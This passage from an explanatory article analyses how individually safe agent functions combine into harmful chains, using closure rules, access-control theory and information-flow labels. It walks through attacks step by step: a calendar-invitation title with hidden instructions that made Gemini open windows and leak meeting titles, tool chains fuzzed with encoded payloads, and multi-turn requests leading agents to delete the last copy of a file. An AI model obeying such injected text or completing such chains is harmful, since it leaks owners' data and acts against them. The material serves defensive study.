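Removing a function also removes every chain of calls that uses it, and never adds a new one. If the software reduces a list of 20 functions to `searchEmails` and `createEvent` for the dentist request, only 32 of the 3.2 million possible chains of five calls remain.

The agent can still search the mail and then add a calendar entry, as the owner asked. Like the shopping list, this task needs both the source and the sink, so if the owner shares the calendar with colleagues, they may see a sentence from a private email.

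*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* includes a stricter rule, adapted from one published by Meta. It forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change something or communicate externally. The software keeps a record of what the agent has had access to, even after withdrawing that access, because the information stays in the conversation. In the paper's simulated attack, this rule stopped an agent from publishing private code after it had lost permission to read it.

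The dentist request combines all three, because strangers can send email, the mailbox is private, and adding an entry changes the calendar. The rule would block the request unless the owner approved an exception or a trusted program passed only the appointment details to a separate session. Starting a new session would not be enough if the agent had to read the mailbox again to find the appointment time.

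## How separately safe functions become unsafe together

When a task needs two functions, a short calculation can show whether they are dangerous together, without trying out millions of chains. But someone first has to write down what each function makes possible and which effects are unacceptable.

### Rules that need several conditions at once

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models an AI system as a finite list of conditions and a set of rules. A condition can be an ability, such as searching the mail, or another fact about the system. Each rule produces its result only when all the conditions in a particular group hold. Spera calls the conditions "capabilities", but they are unrelated to unforgeable references.

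The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the smallest set that contains A and the result of every rule whose conditions it contains. To find it, one applies every applicable rule, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. This process always ends because there are finitely many conditions and none is removed once added.

Spera's example is a travel assistant with 12 conditions. The assistant starts with two of them, an understanding of the request and the traveler's profile, and reaches all 12 in five rounds. The last condition it reaches is a discounted package, which requires a flight, a hotel and insurance together.

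The shopping list example needs three starting conditions:

- *search*: the agent can call `searchEmails`
- *write*: the agent can call `addItemsToShoppingList`
- *shared*: the housemate sees every new item on the list

Three rules connect them to the leak:

- search → mail text in the conversation
- mail text in the conversation + write → mail text on the list
- mail text on the list + shared → leak

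| Starting conditions | What the rules add | Leak? |
|---|---|---|
| search, write | Mail text in the conversation and on the list | No |
| search, shared | Mail text in the conversation | No |
| write, shared | Nothing | No |
| search, write, shared | Mail text in the conversation and on the list, then the leak | Yes |

A reviewer who tested these conditions in pairs would approve all three pairs. Two of the conditions are functions and the third is a setting in the shopping list app, so the phone goes from safe to unsafe when the owner invites a housemate to the list, even though the agent's functions stay the same.

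Testing the conditions in threes would catch this leak but miss a harm that needs four conditions. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and just over a million sets of all sizes. A reviewer who wants to know about one particular phone can instead compute the closure of the conditions that hold on that phone.

### Removing conditions and adding them

Suppose the reviewer forbids some conditions, in this case only the leak. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden condition. Two theorems follow.

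*Every subset of a safe set is safe.* Let B be a subset of a safe set A. The closure of A, cl(A), contains all of B and the result of every rule whose conditions it contains. Since cl(B) is the smallest set with these two properties, it lies inside cl(A). A is safe, so cl(A) contains nothing forbidden, and therefore neither does cl(B).

*The union of two safe sets can be unsafe.* The table shows that {search, write} is safe, and {shared} is safe because no rule applies to it, but their union, {search, write, shared}, is unsafe.

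The subset theorem supports least privilege, since removing a function can never create a new danger in this model. The union theorem formally shows that approving functions one by one is not enough. Spera proves it with an even smaller example, in which two harmless conditions together produce a forbidden one. Any such example needs at least three conditions and at least one rule that requires two of them. If every rule required only one condition, each result would trace back to a single starting condition, so two sets together could reach nothing that one of them couldn't already reach alone.

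Spera admits that the counterexample is simple and that logicians and security researchers have long known the effect. For agents, Spera argues, it means that checks on components can never guarantee the safety of the whole, and that better component design cannot fix this. The claim about design is too strong, because the theorem shows that some sets of rules have the problem, and a developer can sometimes change the rules. For example, if the shopping list app accepted only items from a fixed catalog of groceries, the rule that puts mail text on the list would disappear, and all three starting conditions would be safe together.

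Spera correctly says that an ordinary graph with an arrow from each condition to whatever it produces by itself cannot represent the failure. But the path search behind Miller and Shapiro's arrangement-only bound finds the leak easily, because the path from the mailbox to the housemate exists only when all three starting conditions hold.

Rules with joint conditions are more useful when the harm depends on several paths together. Suppose a bank accepts a transfer only with both a password and a code from a text message. One agent can read saved passwords and another can read text messages. Together they can empty the account, though neither could take money from it alone. A search for paths would show that each agent can send something to the bank, but not that a transfer needs both the password and the code.

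### Computing the closure in linear time

Spera gives a procedure whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rules:

1. Give each rule a counter equal to the number of conditions it needs.
2. Put the starting conditions on a to-do list.
3. Take one condition off the list and subtract one from the counter of every rule that needs it.
4. If a counter reaches zero, put that rule's result on the to-do list, unless it has already been there.
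5. Repeat the last two steps until the list is empty.

In the shopping list example, the counters start at 1, 2 and 2. Taking "search" off the procedure's list reduces the first counter to zero and adds "mail text in the conversation" to that list. "Write" and "shared" each reduce one of the other two counters to 1. The mail text in the conversation then completes the rule that puts mail text on the shopping list, and the mail text on the shopping list completes the rule for the leak. The procedure subtracts five times, once for each condition of each rule.

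With n conditions and m rules with at most k conditions each, computing the closure takes work proportional to n + mk. For 500 conditions and 1,000 rules of three conditions, that is about 3,500 steps, which a phone could do in an instant. The closure ignores order and repetition, so there is no need to check each of the 3.2 million possible chains of five calls. If a chain of any length could cause the leak under these rules, the closure contains the leak.

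Repeating the check also takes little computation. When an app update adds a rule, the software checks whether all of the rule's conditions already hold. If they do, it adds the result to the closure and applies any further rules that the result enables. Otherwise, the closure stays the same. Removing a rule is harder, and the simplest method is to recompute the closure from the beginning.

### How common joint conditions are

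Spera looked for joint conditions in 900 records of tasks that use several tools and found at least one in 383 of them (42.6 percent). The share was 47.4 percent in the 500 records from ToolBench and 36.5 percent in the 400 from TaskBench, both public benchmarks.

For ToolBench, a program inferred which steps depended on which. It marked a record if some step needed several earlier conditions together and no series of single-condition rules could have produced it. Two people also labeled 50 of the records by hand and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). This doesn't measure how well the program agreed with them, and Spera acknowledges that the program may count too many or too few joint conditions. The TaskBench figure is more reliable because that benchmark includes diagrams of how its tools depend on one another. Spera planned to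 repeat the count on two more benchmarks, but the paper lists those results as pending.

The 42.6 percent also doesn't measure danger, because joint conditions can be harmless. In the travel example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. It is still evidence that a reviewer who considered one dependency at a time would misunderstand a large share of ordinary tasks. Measuring how often agents complete harmful chains would require tests on agents.

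The paper also compares planners for these tasks. When the timing came from real records, a simple workflow planner started a step too early, before all of its conditions were met, in 38.2 percent of the cases with joint conditions. A planner based on the closure never does this, by definition. Starting a step too early is usually an ordinary error rather than a leak.

### Claims that fail a check by hand

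The two theorems and the procedure are correct, and a reader can verify them in a few minutes. Several of the paper's more ambitious claims are false or lack a valid proof.

One of these is that the size of the closure is submodular, which means that adding a condition to a set never enlarges the closure by more than adding it to a subset of that set. Spera's three-element example contradicts this. In it, two harmless conditions, u₁ and u₂, together produce a forbidden one, f. Adding u₂ to the empty set enlarges the closure by one element, u₂, but adding it to {u₁} enlarges the closure by two, u₂ and f. In the phone example, adding "write" enlarges the closure by one element when the set is empty, by two when it is {search} and by three when it is {search, shared}. The gains grow because conditions together produce new ones, which is the effect the paper is about.

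The paper uses submodularity to guarantee that a greedy method, which picks whichever condition adds most at each step, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible gain. Without submodularity, the method can do far worse. Suppose conditions a and b produce 100 others only when both are present, while c and d each produce one other on their own. With two picks, the greedy method takes c and d and gains four conditions, counting the picks themselves, while taking a and b would have gained 102.

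An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one condition makes it safe. Checking this for a set of b conditions takes b + 1 closures, each in linear time. For {search, write, shared}, one closure shows that the set is unsafe, and three more show that it becomes safe when any one condition is removed. Smaller subsets need no test, because every subset of a safe set is safe. Spera, however, states that the check is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems that computer scientists expect to have no fast general solution. If that were true, the method above would prove that P equals NP, which Spera does not claim. In the coNP-completeness proof, Spera starts from a related problem about sets and wrongly assumes that it is hard.

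Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long because there may be so many. Suppose a leak requires 30 pieces of information, and two different functions can supply each piece. The 60 functions then contain 2³⁰ minimal unsafe sets, more than a billion. Spera proposes computing the full list once, in advance, so that later checks are quick. But each later check can be done by computing a single closure, which is quick without the list.

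The paper's "safe audit surface", a map of every condition an agent could safely acquire, also has a gap. Its proof relies on a lemma that every safe next step supplies the one missing condition of some rule. The lemma fails in the three-element example, where an agent with nothing can safely acquire u₁ but the only rule is missing two conditions. The map therefore should not serve as a certificate. Anyone who wants a complete list of safe next steps can compute one closure for each candidate, which is still fast.

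### The same rules in Datalog

A second paper by Spera, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), shows that these rules are equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases. A Datalog rule has the form "if p and q, then r", and the closure is everything that follows from the starting facts. Engineers can therefore use existing database methods instead of inventing new ones. The order in which the rules apply also explains how a result was reached. In the shopping list example, it would show the owner that the leak needs the mail search, the list function and the housemate's access, so the owner could decide which to give up.

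The equivalence also shows that adding a fact never cancels a result, so the rules cannot directly express "unless the owner has refused" or "at most one payment". Spera lists conditions that can be withdrawn, and rules that work only some of the time, as topics for further study. A reviewer can represent a confirmation step as a condition, such as "the owner has approved this item", but the rules then treat the approval as permanent.

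The paper repeats the mistaken claim about coNP-completeness. It also attributes the 42.6 percent to a telephone company's customer service system with 12 conditions, instead of to the two public benchmarks. Its example from that system contains an error. A billing agent starts with conditions 1 to 5, and a payment agent starts with conditions 1, 2 and 10. Conditions 3 and 10 together lead to condition 12, which payment card standards forbid. Spera presents the agents as safe separately and unsafe together, but another rule in the same appendix derives condition 3 from condition 1, so the payment agent can reach condition 12 by itself. Comparing the two starting lists doesn't reveal this, but computing the closure of the payment agent's list does, in two steps.

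### Older results on how rights spread

Closure over a fixed list always gives an answer, but a result from Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) is often taken to rule out such analysis. Their paper, *Protection in Operating Systems*, starts with the table behind access control lists, which records each program's rights to each object, and adds commands that change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, and can then enter or delete rights and create or destroy rows and columns. The question is whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that does not already contain it.

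They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every possible set of commands. The table can keep growing as commands create new objects, so a search may never end. But in Spera's model, nobody can create a new kind of condition.

Miller and Shapiro point out that researchers had proved the spread of rights decidable in at least three protection systems, though people often misread the result as proof that it is never decidable. They also call it "depressingly easy" to design a set of rules for which the question is undecidable. Harrison and colleagues give the same warning in the original paper, where they compare their result with one about grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, yet people can prove that a particular programming language's grammar is unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues also give an algorithm for systems in which each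 command performs only one operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper. First, its analysis of single-operation systems ignored commands that delete rights. Second, it defined a leak as any command entering a right into a cell that did not contain it immediately before, so deleting a right and restoring it counts as a leak even if nobody ends up with more access than at the start. They corrected the proof for single-operation systems and proposed comparing each cell with the starting table instead. The general question is undecidable under that definition too, so the main result stands.

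*A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) studied a much more restricted system, now known as the take-grant model. The model represents programs and objects as points in a graph, and rights as labeled arrows between them. A program with the "take" right over another can acquire that program's rights, and a program with the "grant" right over another can share its own rights with it. Programs can also remove their own rights and create any number of new objects. Even so, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can spread from one point to another.

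The take rule applies only when one program has the right to take from another and the other program holds the right being taken. Requiring two conditions together is therefore not what makes the general problem undecidable. However, Jones and colleagues warned that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways, and that people who reason about them informally tend to miss what an attacker could exploit. Developers who design a platform's rules for passing on rights can choose rules they know how to analyze.

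Undecidability is a fairly small concern for an app function list, since the agent cannot pass on its right to call a function. The larger difficulty is that the table records permission, while the leak gives the housemate only authority. Harrison and colleagues could represent indirect reading with a special command that briefly gives one program another's right to read a file if the first has an "indirect read" right over the second. But whoever writes that command has to know about the indirect route.

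Network security has a close parallel. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time (2000)* concerns networked computers that authorities have approved separately for certain classes of data and users. An attacker may be able to move data improperly by going through several of them, without defeating any single computer rated strong enough to protect against that transfer. When the classes of data form a single order, such as from public to secret, the paper's algorithm detects this vulnerability in time proportional to the number of computers and links.

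### Permissions spread over several agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, from July 2026, applies this kind of analysis to a company with many agents. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. An arrow also has to meet a threshold for how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure. The distance between two resources is

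distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F runs from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the resources, and D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. In the paper's example, finance and engineering belong to a division one level below the top, so D is 1. With an F of 1.75, the distance is about 0.22. For two resources in the same finance team, D is 3 and the distance is only about 0.014.

The method then checks for agents that could misuse their influence. In one case, an agent requests the release of something and also writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding. Each agent stays within its own limit, but the requester can influence its own approval. The method also flags any agent that can approve another agent's access while influencing what that agent does, and any influence that connects areas of the company meant to stay separate.

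This would catch two agents that pass mail text to a shared list through saved notes, if the distance meets the threshold. The example sets the threshold at the distance between finance and engineering, which removes a real connection within the finance team from the analysis. The analysis could miss a leak between closely related resources for the same reason. The policy also lists pairs of areas that must stay apart, so it cannot describe a harm that requires three areas when every pair is acceptable.

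The paper tests the method only on an invented company with ten agents. The arrows in its model show possible influence, not actual data transfers, and the model ignores the order of events and the withdrawal of rights. The method is best suited to finding arrangements that a security engineer should examine more closely.

### Writing down every rule

All these methods depend on what people enter into them. The closure can reliably show that functions are safe together only if the rules cover every way functions can combine and the list of forbidden effects covers everything the owner would object to. If the shopping list app adds sharing in an update and nobody adds the matching rule, the closure still contains no leak and the reviewer is wrongly reassured, which is worse than the false alarm an unnecessary rule would cause.

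Android's function descriptions do not supply these rules, which would have to come from several developers and from the owner's settings.

Software could try to learn the rules from records of past tasks. The abstract of Spera's first paper estimates that the number of records needed grows as n²ᵏ for n conditions and rules of up to k conditions. For 20 conditions and k = 3, that is 64 million records, before any allowance for accuracy. A later section of the paper describes the problem as still open. Software would also learn little from records of ordinary tasks about combinations that no agent has yet tried, including those an attacker would look for.

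Even complete rules could not distinguish the noodle request from the leak, because on a shared list both need the same three conditions. A reviewer could not fix this by splitting "mail text" into "recipe text" and "medical text" and forbidding only the medical text from reaching the housemate. `searchEmails` can return both, and the list accepts both, so the closure would still contain the forbidden effect. Software can allow the noodles and stop the doctor's sentence only by checking, while the task runs, which text the agent is passing on.

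## Tests of chained function calls in real and simulated agents

The closure of a set of rules shows whether a harmful chain is possible, but not whether, or how often, a real agent would complete it. Researchers have since tested hand-made and automatically generated chains on agents. An older service without a language model, whose users chained functions themselves, provides a useful comparison.

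### Chains that people set up themselves

If This Then That, or IFTTT, connects online services and household devices through simple rules, formerly called recipes. Each service offers triggers, which are events that can start a rule, and actions that a rule can carry out. A user picks one of each, for example "if I take a photo, upload it to Flickr". As with app functions, the developer of a trigger or action doesn't know what users will combine it with. But a rule always uses the same trigger and action, while an agent chooses which functions to call for each request.

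Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, examined 19,323 different recipes that users had shared publicly by May 2016. They labeled every trigger and action by who could observe the event and who could cause it. A recipe breaks secrecy if it passes information to people who could not otherwise see it, such as by posting a photo from a private phone on a public web page. It breaks integrity if it lets less trusted people control something. For example, a recipe that sets a phone's wallpaper to the most popular photo in an online forum lets the forum's members choose the wallpaper.

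About half of the recipes (49.9 percent) potentially broke at least one of these rules, with 22.9 percent breaking only integrity, 16.7 percent only secrecy, and 10.3 percent both. Some of these violations depended on settings the researchers could not see. If a recipe saved files to a cloud folder, for instance, they assumed the owner shared the folder with a group. The share of recipes that broke a rule under every possible labeling was 37.0 percent.

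Recipes can also form chains that nobody intended, because the action of one can trigger another. Suppose one recipe saves every Facebook photo that the owner is tagged in to an album on their phone, and a second posts every new photo in that album publicly on Flickr. Anyone who can tag the owner on Facebook can then post a photo publicly to the owner's Flickr account. Recipes can trigger each other through physical effects too. If one switches off a fan, the room may warm up enough for another to open the window.

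Surbatovich and colleagues did not know which recipes real people ran together, so they simulated users to estimate how common such chains are. When they drew 30 recipes per user in proportion to popularity, the average user had 1.2 chains, nearly all two recipes long. Half of the chains included a recipe that definitely broke a rule.

A later study, *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020), collected 732 rules from 28 real users. A similar automatic analysis flagged about 57 percent of them. After considering what each rule was for, the researchers concluded that just over 3 percent of all the rules could cause harm by revealing information and 8.6 percent posed a serious integrity risk. Most of the flagged rules did something technically unsafe that was unlikely to hurt anyone.

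The 28 participants came from online forums about home automation, so they may have understood their rules better than most people would. The labels also missed some risks, such as rules that monitored family members and neighbors without their knowledge. Even so, 57 percent is far higher than the shares of realistic harm. A rule that forbids every path from a private source to a shared sink would produce many false alarms for agents too, as it does with the noodle request.

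### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

The owner of an IFTTT recipe chooses which functions to combine, but with an agent, a stranger may be able to influence that choice. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistants in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, using only their own accounts.

At the time, a central model planned each task and passed the steps to specialized agents, each with its own tools. Together, the agents could read and delete calendar events, read email, and operate lights and other household devices through Google Home. On Android phones, they could also open apps and web addresses. Google had already restricted how the agents could work together. Only the central model could start an agent, and each agent returned only its output, not its working material.

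The researchers used that output to get around the restriction:

1. They sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The calendar agent read the events and returned their titles, including the instructions, to the central model.
4. The victim thanked Gemini, which was the cue that the instructions had told the model to wait for.
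5. The central model started the Google Home agent, which opened the windows in the victim's apartment.

Every call in this chain was permitted. The calendar agent never started the Google Home agent directly, so Google's restriction did not apply. The owner had given the assistant access to the windows, presumably to open them by voice, but the instruction to open them came from the title of a stranger's invitation.

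Other invitations made the assistant switch on a boiler or delete a calendar event. The function for opening web addresses allowed much more. The researchers used it to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim, download a file to the phone, and estimate the phone's location from its IP address. In another test, the assistant added the titles of six meetings to a web address and opened it, which sent the titles to a server that recorded them. The two steps, listing events and opening a link, each looked like an ordinary function call.

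The paper describes 14 attack scenarios, but the researchers did not carry out all of them. They say an attacker could use their methods to build a worm that spreads by email, for example, but did not build one. The demonstrated chains worked, but the researchers did not report how often. An attack also required the invitation to appear in the victim's calendar, and Google lets users limit this to invitations from known senders.

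Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. According to the response from Google that they include in the paper, the company made three main changes:

- It required the user's confirmation for more sensitive operations, including ones that cross between apps or control devices.
- It improved the detection and removal of suspicious web addresses.
- It strengthened its defenses against hidden instructions, including a classifier that filters them out.

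Google also reran the original attacks with many variations and said that its tests confirmed the defenses.

Asking the owner to confirm is the most direct remedy for the window attack, because the owner knows whether they asked for the window to be opened. It works less well if the owner approves prompts without reading them. A classifier doesn't require the owner's attention but may miss instructions in a new form.

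Nassi and colleagues rated 73 percent of the threats as high to critical risks. They estimated that a combination of defenses would lower all of them to medium or below. They based this estimate on a scoring scheme for how difficult an attack would be, and did not repeat the attacks against those defenses. One defense would stop the assistant from starting other agents after a tool had brought in outside data. That would have kept the windows closed but would also block the noodle request.

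### From a web page to a command

Nassi and colleagues designed their chains by hand, while Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *ChainFuzzer* and applied it to 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. In one kind of chain they looked for, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a software bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step makes sense for the request, but together the steps let whoever wrote the web page run a program on the user's computer.

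ChainFuzzer first analyzes each tool's code to find places where an input can reach a risky operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It found 199 tools where this can happen. It then works backward to find other tools that could supply the input, either directly or through a saved file. This produced 2,388 possible chains. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found that every link was correct in 91.5 percent.

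Next, ChainFuzzer rewrites a request until the agent, which ran on GPT-5.1, completes the whole chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains. Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts harmful content in the user's request or in outside material such as a web page, and checks whether the content reaches the risky operation.

Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these vulnerabilities required more than one tool. Testing tools one at a time would therefore have missed most of them. The harmful content came from outside material in 140 cases and from the user in the other 225. The cases where it came from the user matter when an agent runs on a company's server and a customer attacks it, but much less on a phone whose owner gives all the instructions.

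The model itself blocked some attacks. On a sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, plain harmful content worked in 18.2 percent of 500 trials. When ChainFuzzer split, encoded or reformatted the content, the rate rose to 88.6 percent. But the sample contained only attacks that had already succeeded, so the higher figure measures how reliably known attacks can be repeated, not how often a new one would work.

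The study also defines success broadly for commands, which account for 121 of the vulnerabilities. It counts an attack as successful as soon as text influenced by the attacker reaches the code that runs commands. Tools designed to run any command they receive are dangerous in almost any chain. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend replacing free-form commands with fixed templates and checked arguments, and allowing web requests only to approved hosts. Both measures check a single call, although most of the vulnerabilities they address involve several calls.

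### Requests that each look harmless

Other chains involve no text from a stranger and no leaked secret. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who has gained access to someone's agent and wants to destroy a patent application. The attacker first asks the agent to compress the document into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything. Finally, the attacker asks the agent to clear out old ZIP files, and the agent deletes the last copy.

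Li and colleagues built 483 such cases, with chains of two to six calls. One model proposed a chain in which only the last call was harmful. A second ran the calls in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed, and a third wrote ordinary-sounding requests for the earlier steps. The software placed those steps in the conversation history of the agent under test, which did not perform them itself. Another model then had up to three turns to persuade the agent to make the final call.

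The attacks succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases on average across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and several open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. All eight are now old. Magistral-Small had the lowest rate, 77.8 percent, partly because it sometimes wasn't capable enough to complete the harmful request.

Much of this success did not depend on the chain. In the 390 cases in the more complex environments, asking for the final action in a single request worked 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent after the earlier steps. The attacker also knew exactly what data and tools were available in these tests. In a comparison on 32 tasks with real file and browser servers, where the attacker had to discover this, GPT-4.1 completed 35.5 percent of the attacks with chains prepared in advance and 12.5 percent without them.

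Warnings in the agent's instructions gave little lasting protection. One instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the possible harms and benefits before each call, considering the whole conversation. It reduced the attack success rate on the first turn from 87.4 to 58.6 percent, but by the third turn the rate was back up to 86.7 percent. GPT-4.1 also judged whether attacks had succeeded, and each result comes from a single run, so small differences between defenses mean little.

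*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) extended this method and tested newer models. The attacker could use up to 20 turns and revised its requests when progress stalled. The paper also tested attacks that placed a harmful task in material the agent read, such as web pages and emails, and spread the instructions over several steps. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on five of the six models.

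| Model | Chain of requests from the user | Task injected through outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 0.0% |

The more recent models were much better at ignoring instructions from outside material, but most were still easy to lead through a chain of requests from the user. One likely reason is that an agent is supposed to do what its user asks. Deleting old ZIP files on request is usually correct, and the owner of a file has the right to destroy it. If an attacker is using the owner's account, the agent has few signs that anything is wrong. A separate program that screened requests for harmful content lowered the rate for chains on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.7 percent, which is still high.

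Later studies in 2026 tested chains of skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that an agent can load for a particular type of work. *CompoSkill* (2026) combined three skills that had each passed a security scan. One exposed sensitive information, another passed it along, and the last could send it out or run a dangerous command. On one agent framework, DeepSeek-V4 assembled the chain in 64.1 percent of attempts and produced the harmful effect in 45.6 percent. GPT-5.4 assembled such chains less often.

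Yet GPT-5.4 did badly in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (October 2026), where chains caused unwanted actions in 84.3 percent of attempts on it, compared with 74.2 percent (512 of 690) across all models. The quality of GPT-5.4's ordinary work changed by only 2.6 percentage points on average during these attacks, so a user who looked only at the finished work might not notice them. The two studies used different chains and tasks, and a model's caution in one is evidently a poor predictor of its behavior in the other.

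*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark from September, tested models against several types of attack. Attacks that combined tools produced the highest failure rate for every model, for example 48 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66 percent for Mistral Large 3.

All these scores will soon be out of date. GPT-5.6 has already succeeded GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never chose the attacker's target in Ahn and Lee's trials on Android. But those trials used a single misleading message. In AgentLAB, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also never carried out an injected task, yet it completed nearly three quarters of the chains.

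### What a check on each call could have stopped

The cases fall into three groups according to what went wrong. In the first, private data reached an outlet. In the second, untrusted text determined which action the agent took. In the third, individually harmless steps led to a harmful state without private data reaching an outlet. A per-call check, which allows or blocks each call regardless of earlier calls, has a different effect on each group.

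| What went wrong | Example | Per-call check that could have stopped it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data reached an outlet | Gemini sent meeting titles to an outside server | Open only approved web addresses | Private text sent to an approved destination, such as a shared shopping list |
| Untrusted text chose an action | An invitation opened the windows | Ask the owner before opening a window | Actions that seem too minor to need approval |
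| Harmless steps added up | The agent deleted the last copy of a document | Ask before deleting many files at once | The same loss through a series of small deletions |

The check catches leaks if the destination itself is suspicious. A list of approved sites would have excluded the server that received the meeting titles, since the owner had no dealings with it. But the housemate's shopping list is a normal destination, so checking where the text goes is not enough.

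When untrusted text leads an agent to take an action, a check on each call can prevent the worst results by limiting what the action can do. For example, a tool that accepts only fixed commands will not run an attacker's program. But if the owner often requests the same action, the call looks identical whether it was prompted by the owner or by text in an invitation. The check can then only require the owner's approval every time or allow the call despite the risk.

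Per-call checks are weakest against steps that are harmless individually but harmful together. Deleting a ZIP file is harmful only if no other copy of its contents exists, and the deletion request does not include that information. The software would have to record that the agent had deleted the original, or look for another copy before deleting the ZIP file. Tracking where data came from would not help in this example, because all the instructions came through the user's account and the document was not sent anywhere. Keeping deleted files in a bin for a while would be simpler, and would also protect an owner who deleted both copies by mistake.

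Some cases belong to more than one group. To leak the meeting titles, the attack had to use untrusted text to make the agent open a web address, then send private data through that address. Stopping either step would have prevented the leak, so a defense does not have to detect the whole chain.

### Why test rates are not rates in ordinary use

Every case in the STAC test was an attack, and the researchers kept only chains they had confirmed could run, so the 91.2 percent success rate is not the share of an agent's chains that are harmful. ChainFuzzer likewise rewrote its requests until the agent followed them. These are sensible ways to find weaknesses, but they leave out requests in which nobody attacks.

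Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to an assistant involves an attack, and that 90 percent of attacks succeed. Harm would then occur in 0.009 percent of requests. If the assistant handled 100 million requests a day, there would still be 9,000 successful attacks daily. The attack frequency is invented, and none of these studies measured the real one. It would also change over time, because attackers would concentrate on whatever worked.

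The tests could also understate the danger, because they include only the attacks that researchers thought of, in environments with a limited set of tools, and a real attacker can keep trying for weeks. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe, though a high rate is good evidence that it has a weakness.

A test made up only of attacks also gives a perfect score to an agent that refuses every request. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing each attack with a similar request that the agent should fulfill. Its attackers are customers who persistently try to persuade a shop's agent to break its stated rules, so it does not test chains of harmless calls. The same pairing would also work for such chains; in the ZIP example, the matching task would be to delete old archives whose contents the owner still has elsewhere.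 In TACT-Bench, two defenses reduced failures under attack by only 8 to 9 percent on average and did not consistently improve a combined score for resisting attacks and doing legitimate work.

The studies of agents also don't cover accidents, such as a model copying from the wrong email, because they all involve an attacker. Measuring how often accidents happen would require checking where each piece of text ended up in a large number of ordinary requests. Cobb and colleagues did something similar for IFTTT by examining the rules that people actually used, and found far less harm than the labels alone suggested. An equivalent study of agents would be harder, because an agent can choose a different chain each time its owner makes the same request.

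## Limits that travel with the data

The noodle request and the leak differ only in the text the agent carries from the mailbox to the shopping list. Software could attach a limit to that text when it leaves the mailbox and check the limit when the agent tries to put it on the list. The software's designers then have to consider where each piece of data may go, as well as which functions the agent can call.

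This approach is called information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, using a labeling scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning.

### Labels for readers and writers

A confidentiality label lists the people who may read a piece of data. If a program combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose Lisa sent her recipe to the owner and the housemate, while the doctor wrote only to the owner. Software could label each email with its sender and recipients:

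- Lisa's email: owner, housemate, Lisa
- The doctor's email: owner, doctor
- Any text that draws on both: owner

An integrity label lists everyone who may have influenced the data. The list grows when data is combined, because anyone who could have influenced either piece could have influenced the result. A simpler version has only two labels, trusted and untrusted, and marks combined data as untrusted if any part of it is.

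Costa and colleagues derive two rules from these labels. The confidentiality rule lets an agent send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. The owner and the housemate can both read the shared list, so the agent may add the ingredients from Lisa's email but not the sentence from the doctor's email. If Lisa had written only to the owner, the rule would block the ingredients too, although she would hardly mind the housemate seeing them. The rule depends on accurate labels, and an email's sender and recipients are only a rough guide to who may read it.

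The integrity rule lets an agent take a consequential action only if the choice of function and its arguments come from trusted data. Applied strictly, it would stop the agent from using anything it found in an email as an argument to such an action. A looser policy can require trusted data for the choice of function and the recipient, but accept untrusted text as the content of a message.

### Hiding text from the model that plans

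These labels are hard to use with a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation influenced a particular word of output. Costa and colleagues therefore give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read, so a single untrusted email makes all later output untrusted. In AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, a simple agent running GPT-4o completed 93 percent of tasks without these checks and 20 percent with them.

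Their own system, Fides, keeps such data out of the conversation. When a function returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose the owner asks the agent to read the latest emails and create a calendar event if someone has proposed a meeting:

1. The agent calls the mail function, and Fides stores the emails in a variable.
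2. The planning model asks a second, isolated model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The isolated model has no tools, and the software restricts its answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads that answer.
4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes this variable to the calendar function without seeing its contents.

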